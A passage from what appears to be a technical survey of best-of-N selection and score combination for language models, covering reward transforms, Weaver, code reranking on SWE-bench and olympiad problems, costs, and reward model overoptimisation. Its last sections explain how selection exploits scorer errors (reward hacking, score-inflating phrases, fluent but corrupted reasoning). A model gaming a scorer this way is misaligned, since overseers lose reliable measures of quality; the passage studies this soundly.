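Subtracting the reference reward removes the arbitrary offset, since both rewards include it. As before, σ turns the difference into the probability of being preferred. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so u is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good on every property. This holds only if the judgements are independent for a given output, meaning the verdict on helpfulness gives no further information about the verdict on harmlessness.

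Wang and colleagues give an example with two properties. One output has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each. Another has a 45% chance on the first property and a 99% chance on the second.

| Output | Rewards above reference | Sum of rewards | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 2.2 and 2.2 | 4.4 | 81% |
| 45% and 99% | −0.2 and 4.6 | 4.4 | 45% |

Adding raw rewards gives a tie, while adding transformed rewards favours the balanced output. This is because raw rewards keep rising long after an output is good enough. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference adds 2.3 to the raw reward, which could offset a fall from 90% to 47% on another property. After the transform, the same improvement adds only 0.009.

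With a single scorer, the transform cannot change the result of best-of-N, because it keeps the candidates in the same order. It can change the ranking only when a system adds several scores.

The team tested the combination on chatbot answers, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They drew up to 191 answers per prompt and returned the one with the highest combined score. Each property's reference was an estimate of the generator's median reward for that prompt. A selected answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in the selection, scored it above the generator's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, and the answers it selected had more balanced scores.

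The test somewhat favoured the transform, because the definition of a win closely matched what the transform was designed to maximise. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human preference data as the smaller models, so it could share some of their mistakes.

Choosing a reference for each property replaces choosing weights. With a lower reference for one property, candidates satisfy it sooner, and the other property then has more influence. For harmlessness alone, the team used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference, and for helpfulness alone they used the 85th percentile of the generator's rewards. A reference taken from the generator's own outputs defines "good" only relative to those outputs. If most of its stories bring the dead brother back to life, a story with the same mistake can still beat the median.

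Later work changed the shape of the transform. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took theirs from economic theory about how much an extra unit of a good is worth to someone who has little or plenty of it. With the settings they found best, the transformed reward is

T(r) = log(r − τ + 1) when r is above the threshold τ, and 2(r − τ) otherwise

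Rewards of 3 and −1 have the same sum as rewards of 1 and 1. With τ = 0, transforming both rewards in each pair before adding them gives −0.6 for the first pair and 1.4 for the second.

The team applied the transform only to the harmlessness reward while training Gemma 2B, a small language model. Excluding ties, a larger model judged the resulting model's outputs less harmful than those of a model trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons, and more helpful in 52%. When the team removed the extra penalty below the threshold, helpfulness fell sharply because the model began to evade questions.

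The best threshold in that experiment was zero for every prompt. Wang and colleagues had argued that a fixed threshold is meaningless for this kind of reward model. In their training tests, a fixed reference of zero did worse than applying no transform. The two experiments used different models, and the arbitrary offsets may vary less between prompts in some reward models than in others. A designer can check this by comparing the median reward across prompts.

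*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes another variant, which averages σ(r − r(ref)) over several reference answers and leaves out the logarithm. It is meant to keep a reward within bounds during training. If used to combine scores, it would only weakly require a candidate to do well on all of them, because without the logarithm, falling from a 1% to a 0.01% chance of beating the reference barely lowers the score.

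### Weaver: estimating reliability from agreement

The rules so far mostly concern specialised ensembles. In a redundant ensemble, where every scorer estimates the same thing, each scorer's weight should reflect its reliability. Equal votes, as in Multi-Agent Verification, give the worst scorer as much influence as the best.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B and found that weighting the scores beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. This gain depended on fitting the weights to all the true answers. Using only 1% of them lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average. On MATH500, a classifier fitted to so few labels chose a correct answer 70.5% of the time, worse than taking the first answer generated (78.0%). Their method, Weaver, needs only a few labels because it estimates the scorers' reliability mainly from how often they agree.

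**Converting scores to votes.** Weaver rescales each scorer's outputs to between 0 and 1, then turns them into votes for "correct" or "incorrect". It sets the cut-offs using a small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions. In one of the Weaver team's tests, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, 84.5% with cut-offs based on 1% of the labels, and 87.5% with 5%. Another of the team's tests reached 87.5% with only 1%, so the exact number of labels needed is unclear.

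**Dropping poor scorers.** A scorer that approves nearly every answer does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Weaver uses the labelled sample to estimate the share of answers that are correct. If that share is between 20% and 80%, it drops scorers that approve fewer than 20% or more than 80% of answers. If the share is below 20%, it drops only scorers that approve too many answers, and if the share is above 80%, it drops only those that approve too few. Dropping scorers at both extremes raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 72.7%.

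**Estimating accuracy from agreement.** Suppose three scorers make independent errors and are equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. If two of them have accuracies a and b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Let c be twice the agreement rate minus 1. The formula then simplifies to c = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Three scorers form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. For the first scorer, the solution is

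2a₁ − 1 = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose the first and second scorers agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so 2a₁ − 1 = 0.8 and the first scorer's accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for the second and 60% for the third, without needing to know which answers are correct.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%, because scorers that are usually wrong also agree with each other. Weaver therefore has to assume that most scorers do better than chance, which is another reason to drop the bad ones. Its full version estimates how often each scorer approves correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones, using the values that best fit all pairs of scorers at once.

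**Combining the votes.** Weaver uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes into a probability that an answer is correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the 90% scorer approves an answer that the 80% and 60% scorers reject. The odds that it is correct are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5

or a probability of 60%. A majority vote would have rejected it. The answer with the highest probability wins.

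This calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that if we know whether an answer is correct, one scorer's vote gives no further information about another's. Shared errors break this assumption and can badly distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose two scorers are copies of each other with 60% accuracy, and an independent third has 80%. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 56% of the time. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 56% for the third.

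Real scorers are rarely exact copies of one another, so their agreement can be informative. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report in *Weaver*, a short account of the method, that when at least 20 scorers agreed on a GPQA Diamond question, their joint decision was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when the scorers split evenly.

### How much the weighting adds

Across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer and 72.2% for majority voting. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, was 91.9%. The reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 86.7%. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and scorers of similar size, Weaver averaged 70.0%, while coverage was 97.4%.

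Most of the improvement came from having many scorers, with less from weighting them. The plain average in the paper's main comparison used only ten reward models, chosen by public leaderboard rank, and reached 69.1%. Elsewhere in the paper, a stronger ensemble that also used a plain average scored a mean of 85.3% on the same four tests, compared with 87.9% for Weaver.

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, reran both methods on Weaver's data and found a similar difference of 3.3 points. They consider full independence "unlikely to hold in practice", and an older method that relies on it did worse than a plain average in seven of ten settings. Their own method, FUSE, uses no labels. It chooses vote cut-offs that make the scorers' errors look as independent as possible, which it can check from the votes alone. It then estimates how likely each answer is to be correct and fits the weights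 to those estimates.

| Test | Random choice | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 70B generator | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| GPQA, 8B generator | 28.3% | 37.8% | 47.1% | 40.5% |
| MATH500, 8B generator | 49.9% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |

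Neither weighted method always helps. On the Olympiad problems, nine scorers had similar accuracy and nearly independent errors, and nothing beat a plain average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields, Lee and colleagues removed every question that had no correct candidate, so a perfect chooser would have scored 100%. FUSE scored only about two points higher than random choice. Weighting can't do much when none of the scorers can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

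*CARE* (2026) takes another approach to dependence. It assumes that judges' scores reflect both quality and hidden influences, such as a preference for length or a certain style, and tries to separate the two. It reports more accurate combined scores than voting, averaging and earlier methods based on agreement.

### Replacing the ensemble with one small scorer

Running 33 scorers on 100 answers takes far more computation than writing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to read a question and an answer and predict Weaver's probability that the answer is correct. Training a small model to imitate a larger system is called distillation.

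The small scorer kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy according to the paper's abstract (98.2% according to its main text) and cut the computation for scoring by 99.97%. Total computation fell less, by about 97%, because the generator still has to write 100 answers.

The small scorer needs to train on many questions from the same test. When it trained on 80% of a test's questions, its accuracy on the rest averaged 86.0%. With 5%, the average was 68.4%, no better than taking the first answer. Distillation is therefore better suited to a system that will handle thousands of similar requests than to one that faces new kinds of task.

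### Combining scorers within and across properties

Agreement between scorers can show how reliable they are only if they judge the same property. If a method like Weaver received votes on relevance, order and character, it would treat every disagreement as a scorer's error, and it might give the least weight to the scorer whose property was least related to the others.

A system with several scorers for each property can first average or weight the scores within each property, then apply a product, minimum or filter across properties. In the lighthouse example, A's character score of 0.30 came from one scorer. If two more character scorers give A 0.80 and 0.70, its average for character rises to 0.60. If B's and C's scores stay the same, A now has the highest product, 0.513, as well as the highest mean. B still has the highest minimum, 0.70 to A's 0.60.

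## What reranking adds in mathematics and code, and what it costs

Researchers can check a mathematical answer against an answer key, and they can check a program almost as conclusively with hidden tests. They can therefore measure how much a perfect chooser would gain and how much of that gain a real scorer obtains. Several of the results below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues reported in open-source software projects. For each issue, an AI agent edits the project's code, and the edit, called a patch, succeeds if it passes tests that the agent never sees.

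### Running tests and reading code

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to generate 26 patches for each issue. A single attempt solved 34.4% of issues, and at least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4%, so a perfect reranker would have added 30 percentage points.

The team built two scorers. The first ran each patch against model-written tests meant to reproduce the reported fault. A patch scored one point per test passed, or zero if it did worse than other patches on the project's existing tests. The second, a 14-billion-parameter model, took the issue, the patch and the record of the agent's work as input and estimated the probability that the patch was correct, without running any code.

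| Selection rule | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading only | 42.8% |
| Tests only | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect chooser | 64.4% |

Each scorer alone levelled off at about 43%, for different reasons. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones, so many patches tied. A few tests passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The reading scorer could separate tied patches, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. When the team trained it on patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, although only the patch determines whether the code works. In one failed attempt that the scorer approved, its attention was mostly on the agent's statements that the fix worked.

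The combined rule keeps only the patches that the reading scorer rates highest, then ranks them by the number of tests passed plus the scorer's probability. Suppose patches A and B both pass eight tests and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, while patch C passes nine tests but has a probability of 0.1. If the first step removes C, B wins with 8.9 points to A's 8.3. Without that step, C would win with 9.1. Filtering first raised the share of issues solved from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it kept harmful tests from moving poor patches up the ranking.

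Both scorers estimate correctness, so they form a redundant ensemble. Combining them beat the better scorer alone by 7.3 points because they used different evidence and made different mistakes.

### A hand-built reranker and the model that replaced it

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more elaborate system. The company entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs for each of six problems, and their score for each part of a problem is the highest that any of their submissions earned on it.

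For each part, the system worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It also wrote 256 test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them.
3. The system scored each program using a learned scorer, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public tests.
4. It averaged the scores within each group, subtracted a penalty for every program already submitted from that group, and submitted the best program from the leading group.

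OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years. The system scored 213 points, compared with 156 for 50 random submissions. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The reranker therefore closed about 28% of the gap between 156 and 362 points.

On Codeforces, a programming contest site, discarding programs that failed the public tests accounted for 70% of the improvement from selection. The model's rating was 1807 without selection, 2092 with this simple filter, and 2214 with the full procedure.

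OpenAI's next model, o3, reached 2724 on Codeforces without any of these methods. On the 2024 Olympiad problems it scored 396 points, again with 50 submissions per problem. It had learned to do some of the checking itself, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast program to be submitted.

This result is the main evidence that stronger generators make elaborate reranking unnecessary. However, OpenAI still sampled 1,024 candidates per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate, which is reranking with a very simple scorer. The published scores don't include o3 with the older procedure, so we can't tell from them whether better selection would have raised its score further.

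The simple scorer worked less well for another model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model anyone can download, to generate 5,000 programs for each part of the 2025 Olympiad problems. They compared several ways to choose the 50 submissions.

| Selection rule | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
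| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Random | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs matched the majority | 314 |
| Groups ranked by a model in paired comparisons | 447 |

The last method won a gold medal. It grouped programs by their outputs, as o1-ioi did, then used gpt-oss-120b to compare one program from each group with those from ten other groups. Reasoning length was useful only for choosing a program within a group. The method scored 447 points when the program with the longest reasoning represented each group, compared with 406 when the representative was random. OpenAI reported 533 points at the same contest but did not disclose its method.

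### Selection with newer generators

Selection still helps in results from 2026, but the gains vary widely. The last column below gives the share of the possible gain that each selector achieved.

| Generator and test | Candidates | Single attempt | Selected | Coverage | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Three different models, SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
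| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, BrowseComp | 3 | 71.5% | 79.8% | About 83% | About 70% |

The first row comes from *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, in which one set of model calls rejected doubtful patches and another compared the rest in pairs. For 89% of the issues this system failed to solve, the batch contained no correct patch, so a better scorer could not have helped much. Drawing 16 patches instead of 8 raised coverage by only 0.2 points, so more attempts by the same model could not have helped much either.

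The same paper tested mathematics. On the harder MATH problems, selection raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, with coverage of 75.0%. On a set of difficult formal proofs, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 25.0%, but coverage was 32.3% and the improvement could have been due to chance.

Kwok and colleagues produced the second and third rows with the probability-weighted scores described earlier. In the second row, each of the three candidates came from a different model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% by itself, so choosing among the three candidates added only 1.4 points.

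NVIDIA's report on its own models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), applies the same method. Nemotron 3.5 Super makes several independent attempts at a task, then judges them itself. Selection raised its success rate from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, another coding test. On three versions of SWE-bench, the gains were only 1.1 to 2.4 points.

Some of this variation comes from what information the judge has. In *Inference-Time Amplification*, a judge choosing among patches from Qwen3.6-27B achieved 24% of the possible gain. When it could also consult the project's code, it achieved 40% on the same patches.

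Even a nearly perfect scorer can still bring only a small gain. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had coding agents build predictive models and kept the best of several attempts according to a measured test score. A perfect scorer would have done almost no better, yet keeping the best of ten attempts raised the typical model's ROC-AUC by only 0.014. The main benefit was protection against an unusually bad attempt.

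The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim about stronger generators. Stronger generators have made some hand-tuned contest procedures obsolete, and selection adds less when a model succeeds more often on a given test. But current systems still benefit from several attempts and a general-purpose judge, especially on tasks they often fail. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, so the gain for the best generators at the end of 2026 is uncertain.

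### Using a verifier's comments to write new candidates

When every candidate is wrong, the verifier's comments may still identify the errors. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) uses those comments to write better candidates.

The Verify–Repair–Reselect method first lists criteria for a correct answer without looking at any candidate. A verifier then judges each candidate on each criterion as satisfied, violated or unknown, and must cite evidence. The method turns these judgements into scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores for the required criteria.

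If no candidate reaches 0.5, or at least three required judgements are unknown, the generator writes three more candidates:

- a repair of the leading candidate
- a repair of the runner-up
- a new solution that takes a different approach

The method discards new programs that are duplicates, fail to compile, or fail the public tests. The verifier then compares the remaining ones with the program that originally ranked first, so a faulty repair doesn't automatically replace a good answer.

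Tomihari and Ichikawa compared this method with the ranking method of Kwok and colleagues, using two models on eight tests of code and reasoning. The new method did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in three. Most differences were small, and the largest was 4.0 points, for Qwen3-32B on GPQA Diamond.

LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, shows where the gains came from.

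| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by ranking alone | 87.6% | 78.6% |
| Solved with repair | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| Problems with no correct candidate at first | 117 | 215 |
| Of these, solved with repair | 18 | 7 |

No ranking method could have solved those 25 problems. With Gemma, they account for the whole improvement, because the new method solved four fewer problems than ranking did among those whose first batch contained both right and wrong programs. The new method also chose wrongly on 18 problems that had a correct candidate at the start, which cancelled out the 18 it recovered, so its final accuracy equalled the coverage of the original batch.

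The comparison gave the new method up to three more candidates than the ranking method. Drawing three more ordinary candidates would also have solved some of the 117 problems, so it is unclear how much the verifier's comments contributed.

### Scoring whole answers as energies

Some faults exist only in an answer as a whole. Each day of a travel plan may look affordable while the total exceeds the budget. Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, give each complete answer a number called its energy, and the answer with the lowest energy wins. Apart from the reversed sign, the learned part works much like a reward model, since it trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The total is

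E(x, y) = μ(x, y) + λC(x, y)

Here μ is the average energy from five small learned scorers, C is a penalty that a program calculates exactly, and λ is the penalty's weight. Suppose plan A has a learned energy of 1.0 and breaks no rules, while plan B has a learned energy of 0.4 but exceeds the budget, for a penalty of 0.5. With λ = 2, B's total is 1.4, so A ranks first with its lower total of 1.0.

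The five scorers share one model with 149 million parameters. If they disagree strongly about which candidate should win, or if the winner breaks a rule, the system can request more candidates or decline to answer.

With 32 candidates from four generators, the system beat a single answer from the larger Qwen-72B on all five tests. It scored 67.7% on reasoning about short narratives, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 68.0%. Its violation score on travel plans was 53% lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. The method was strongest where a program could check the rules, while larger models were still better at understanding narratives and code.

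On programming problems, the learned scorers gave higher scores to candidates formatted in one particular style. The team discovered this by changing the candidates' style. Retraining the last layer removed the bias without lowering accuracy.

### What N candidates and m scorers cost

If writing a candidate costs g and scorer j costs cⱼ per candidate, the cost of one request is

N × (g + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

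Suppose a coding agent's attempt costs $0.10 and each of three scorers costs $0.02 per candidate. Sixteen candidates cost $1.60 to generate and $0.96 to score, for a total of $2.56, about 26 times the cost of a single attempt. The waiting time grows much less because the attempts can run at the same time.

Comparing candidates in pairs can take far more computation, because N candidates form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. To reduce this, Kwok and colleagues arrange the candidates in a circle and compare neighbours, then compare every candidate with the k leaders. This takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. With two leaders, 100 candidates need 297 comparisons instead of 4,950, but five candidates need 12, more than the ten possible pairs, so the method doesn't reduce comparisons for small batches.

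Each comparison may also need several evaluations. Tomihari and Ichikawa ran this method with five programs per problem, three criteria and four repetitions, which required up to 144 evaluations. With Gemma on LiveCodeBench, ranking the programs took 156 seconds per problem, compared with 40 seconds for writing them. Samadi and colleagues used about 7.3 billion tokens to write their candidates and another 7.3 billion to rank them.

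Judging was cheaper in the experiment with GPT-5.4 nano. With one vote per pair, the system solved 75.5% of issues at $0.97 each, and with three votes it solved 76.2% at $1.10. The two extra votes added only $0.13, so most of the money probably went on writing the eight candidates. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly solved 76.4% at $1.05 each. The set-ups differed, but the results suggest that a small model with selection can cost as much as a larger model alone.

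### Three ways to lower the cost

The table applies three savings to the invented prices above. It assumes that a cheap scorer costs $0.001 per candidate.

| Arrangement | Writing | Scoring | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates, three full scorers | $1.60 | $0.96 | $2.56 |
| Cheap scorer first, full scorers on the best four | $1.60 | $0.26 | $1.86 |
| One cheap distilled scorer | $1.60 | $0.02 | $1.62 |
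| Trained generator, single attempt | $0.10 | None | $0.10, plus training |

**Screening** discards weak candidates before the more compute-intensive scorers run. It needs little preparation where a quick test exists, as with the public tests on Codeforces. It can also improve accuracy, as the first cut did for Jain and colleagues. However, the first scorer may discard the only good candidate, which later scorers cannot recover.

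Some screening signals require almost no extra computation. Many language models send each token through only a few of their internal components. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) uses these routes to choose among 16 attempts at each SWE-bench issue. On issues where the choice could matter, this added 4 to 5 points over a random choice for each of three models. The method needs no separate scorer, but it requires access to the model's internals.

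**Distillation** reduced Weaver's 33 scorers to one small one, and it can also shorten a single judge. *FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) attached a small trained component to a judge after 24 of its 36 layers, so the last third never had to run. The component learned to reproduce the full judge's probabilities from 1,600 coding attempts, without labels showing which had succeeded. On 100 new tasks with about eight attempts each, the full judge picked a successful attempt 74 times, the shortened version 74 to 75 times on average, and random choice 55 times. With so few tasks, the true difference between the two judges could be about eight tasks in either direction. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, the shortened judge was 1.6 times as fast.

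Neither method reduces the cost of generating candidates. At the prices above, even free scoring would cut the total cost by only 38%, while generating eight candidates instead of 16 would cut it by half.

**Training the generator on selected outputs** shifts most of the cost to a one-time expense before use. A system draws many candidates for a set of training tasks, keeps the successful ones, and trains the generator to produce similar outputs. If this cost $10,000 at the prices above, and one attempt then did as well as the best of 16 had before, the process would pay for itself after about 4,100 requests.

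Jain and colleagues made their generator by running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks with automatic tests, keeping 3,321 successful attempts and training a smaller model on them. The smaller model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 34.4%. Much of this gain may come from imitating a stronger model, so it does not show what a generator could learn from its own selected outputs. A version with 14 billion parameters had almost stopped improving after about 800 examples.

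Selection still helps after training. The model that Jain and colleagues trained gained 16.6 points when their two scorers chose among its patches. Selection also added 9.2 points on Terminal-Bench for Nemotron 3.5 Super, which had already been through reinforcement learning in which scorers rated its attempts.

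## What happens when selection pushes hard on an imperfect scorer

Compute limits the number of candidates, and so do the scorer's mistakes, as Cobbe and colleagues found with their mathematics verifier. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate favours good outputs, but also those that the scorer overrates.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose each candidate has a true quality Q, and the scorer reports

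S = Q + E

where E is an error unrelated to Q. Let both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each supplies half of a high score. The winner's true quality is about 1.25. The scorer is right on average over all candidates, but it overrates the winner by a factor of two. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

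Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. The share of a score's excess over the average that reflects real quality is

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

If the error's variance is four times that of quality, only a fifth of the excess is real.

An inflated score does no harm by itself. In the example with equal variances, true quality keeps rising with N:

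| Candidates | Winning score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

The noisy scorer's choice from 16 candidates is about as good as a perfect scorer's choice from six. But no number of candidates makes the result worse, so a fall in quality must have a cause other than noise.

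### What makes quality fall

One cause is that very large errors are more common than very high quality. Suppose one candidate in 100 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score without changing its quality. The chance that a batch includes such a candidate is 15% for 16 candidates, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256. When one is present, it nearly always wins, though its quality is only average. The winner's true quality is now 1.07 for 16 candidates, 0.93 for 64 and 0.58 for 256. With 1,000 candidates it recovers to about 1.06, because a batch then contains about ten candidates with the phrase and the scorer can still pick a good one.

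If errors can be arbitrarily large, quality may never recover. When a candidate scores 10 and both quality and error are normally distributed, the most likely explanation is 5 points of each. If the error instead has a heavy tail, extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, if the probability of a large error shrinks only with the cube of its size, a quality of 0 with an error of 10 is over 30,000 times as likely as an even split. As N grows, the winner's quality then drifts back towards the generator's average, while its score keeps rising.

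Independent errors with thin tails are much safer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if an independent error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, then raising the score threshold increases expected quality without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Even a strong overall correlation between a measure and the goal offers little protection against over-selection when the discrepancy between them is heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives an example with such a discrepancy and a correlation of 0.9, where selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Best-of-N with more than a few candidates is far more selective than that.

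Quality can also fall when the scorer rewards a feature that helps only in moderation. A relevance scorer might learn that good continuations tend to repeat words from the prompt, such as "lighthouse", "letter" and "brother". A few repetitions keep the story on its subject, but mentioning the dead brother's letter in every sentence makes it tiresome.

Suppose the score is k, the number of repetitions in a 100-word passage, while true quality is 10k − k². Quality then peaks at five repetitions and returns to zero at ten. If the generator's passages average three repetitions with a standard deviation of 2, and the counts are roughly normal, selection has this effect:

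| Candidates | Average repetitions in the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 17 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 23 |
| 16 | 6.5 | 21 |
| 64 | 7.7 | 17 |
| 256 | 8.7 | 11 |

This scorer counts repetitions perfectly, so it makes no random errors. On most ordinary passages, a higher count means a better passage, and the relationship reverses only at the high counts that selection reaches. Gao and colleagues give answer length as a similar example. If longer answers were always better in the scorer's training data, the scorer will keep rating longer answers higher past the point where length helps.

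Fluency can also mislead a scorer. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes tests in which corrupted reasoning steps kept a high reward as long as they still read fluently.

### How far best-of-N can move the output

The KL divergence given earlier, log N − (N − 1)/N, is 1.84 for 16 candidates and 3.17 for 64. Each further doubling of N adds at most 0.69.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula gives an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a generator can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, even if selection always returns the better answer. The formula, however, grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. It is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice in a batch. If no output has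 a probability above one in a million, the formula overstates the divergence for 16 candidates by less than 0.0005. Stories of any length easily meet that condition, but short factual answers often do not.

Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample from the generator, because an output must appear in the batch to be selected. A fault that the generator produces once in a million stories can reach a rate of at most 16 in a million with best-of-16.

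Reinforcement learning has no such limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, training can shift a little probability onto outputs with enormous scores. The average score then rises sharply while KL divergence stays small and true quality doesn't improve. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N avoids this severe failure for a broad class of scores, because the winning score can grow no faster than a power of log N. The class includes many tails heavier than the normal distribution's, but not the cubic tail in the example above. Quality can still fall, as the earlier examples show, but a large drop requires many candidates.

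### The founding experiment

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to judge a vast number of selected outputs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary requests, then trained proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

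As N rose, the gold score first climbed and then fell. The team fitted this curve to it:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the improvement in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants for a given scorer. The term αd is the gain from selection and βd² is the growing loss. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives the first expression as the peak height.) With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

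| Candidates | KL divergence | d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Past the peak, the gain falls slowly at first. Going from 147 candidates to 1,000 takes almost seven times as much generation compute and loses only 5% of the gain. Stopping at 16 keeps 90% of it.

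The team chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000. Its predictions were accurate, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data the team had already seen.

Gao and colleagues argue that independent noise explains some of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They argue that it cannot explain why the gold score falls, because quality always rises with stronger selection when errors are normally distributed. They attribute the fall mainly to selection reaching outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data, where features such as length no longer indicate quality.

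The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and the results for one prompt can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 candidates under a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", the right answer. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above "A sponge", so the gold model can be wrong too.

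The team varied several other things:

- **Scorer size.** Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as they grew, so the same amount of selection did less damage.
- **Training data.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help, while four times as many comparisons did.
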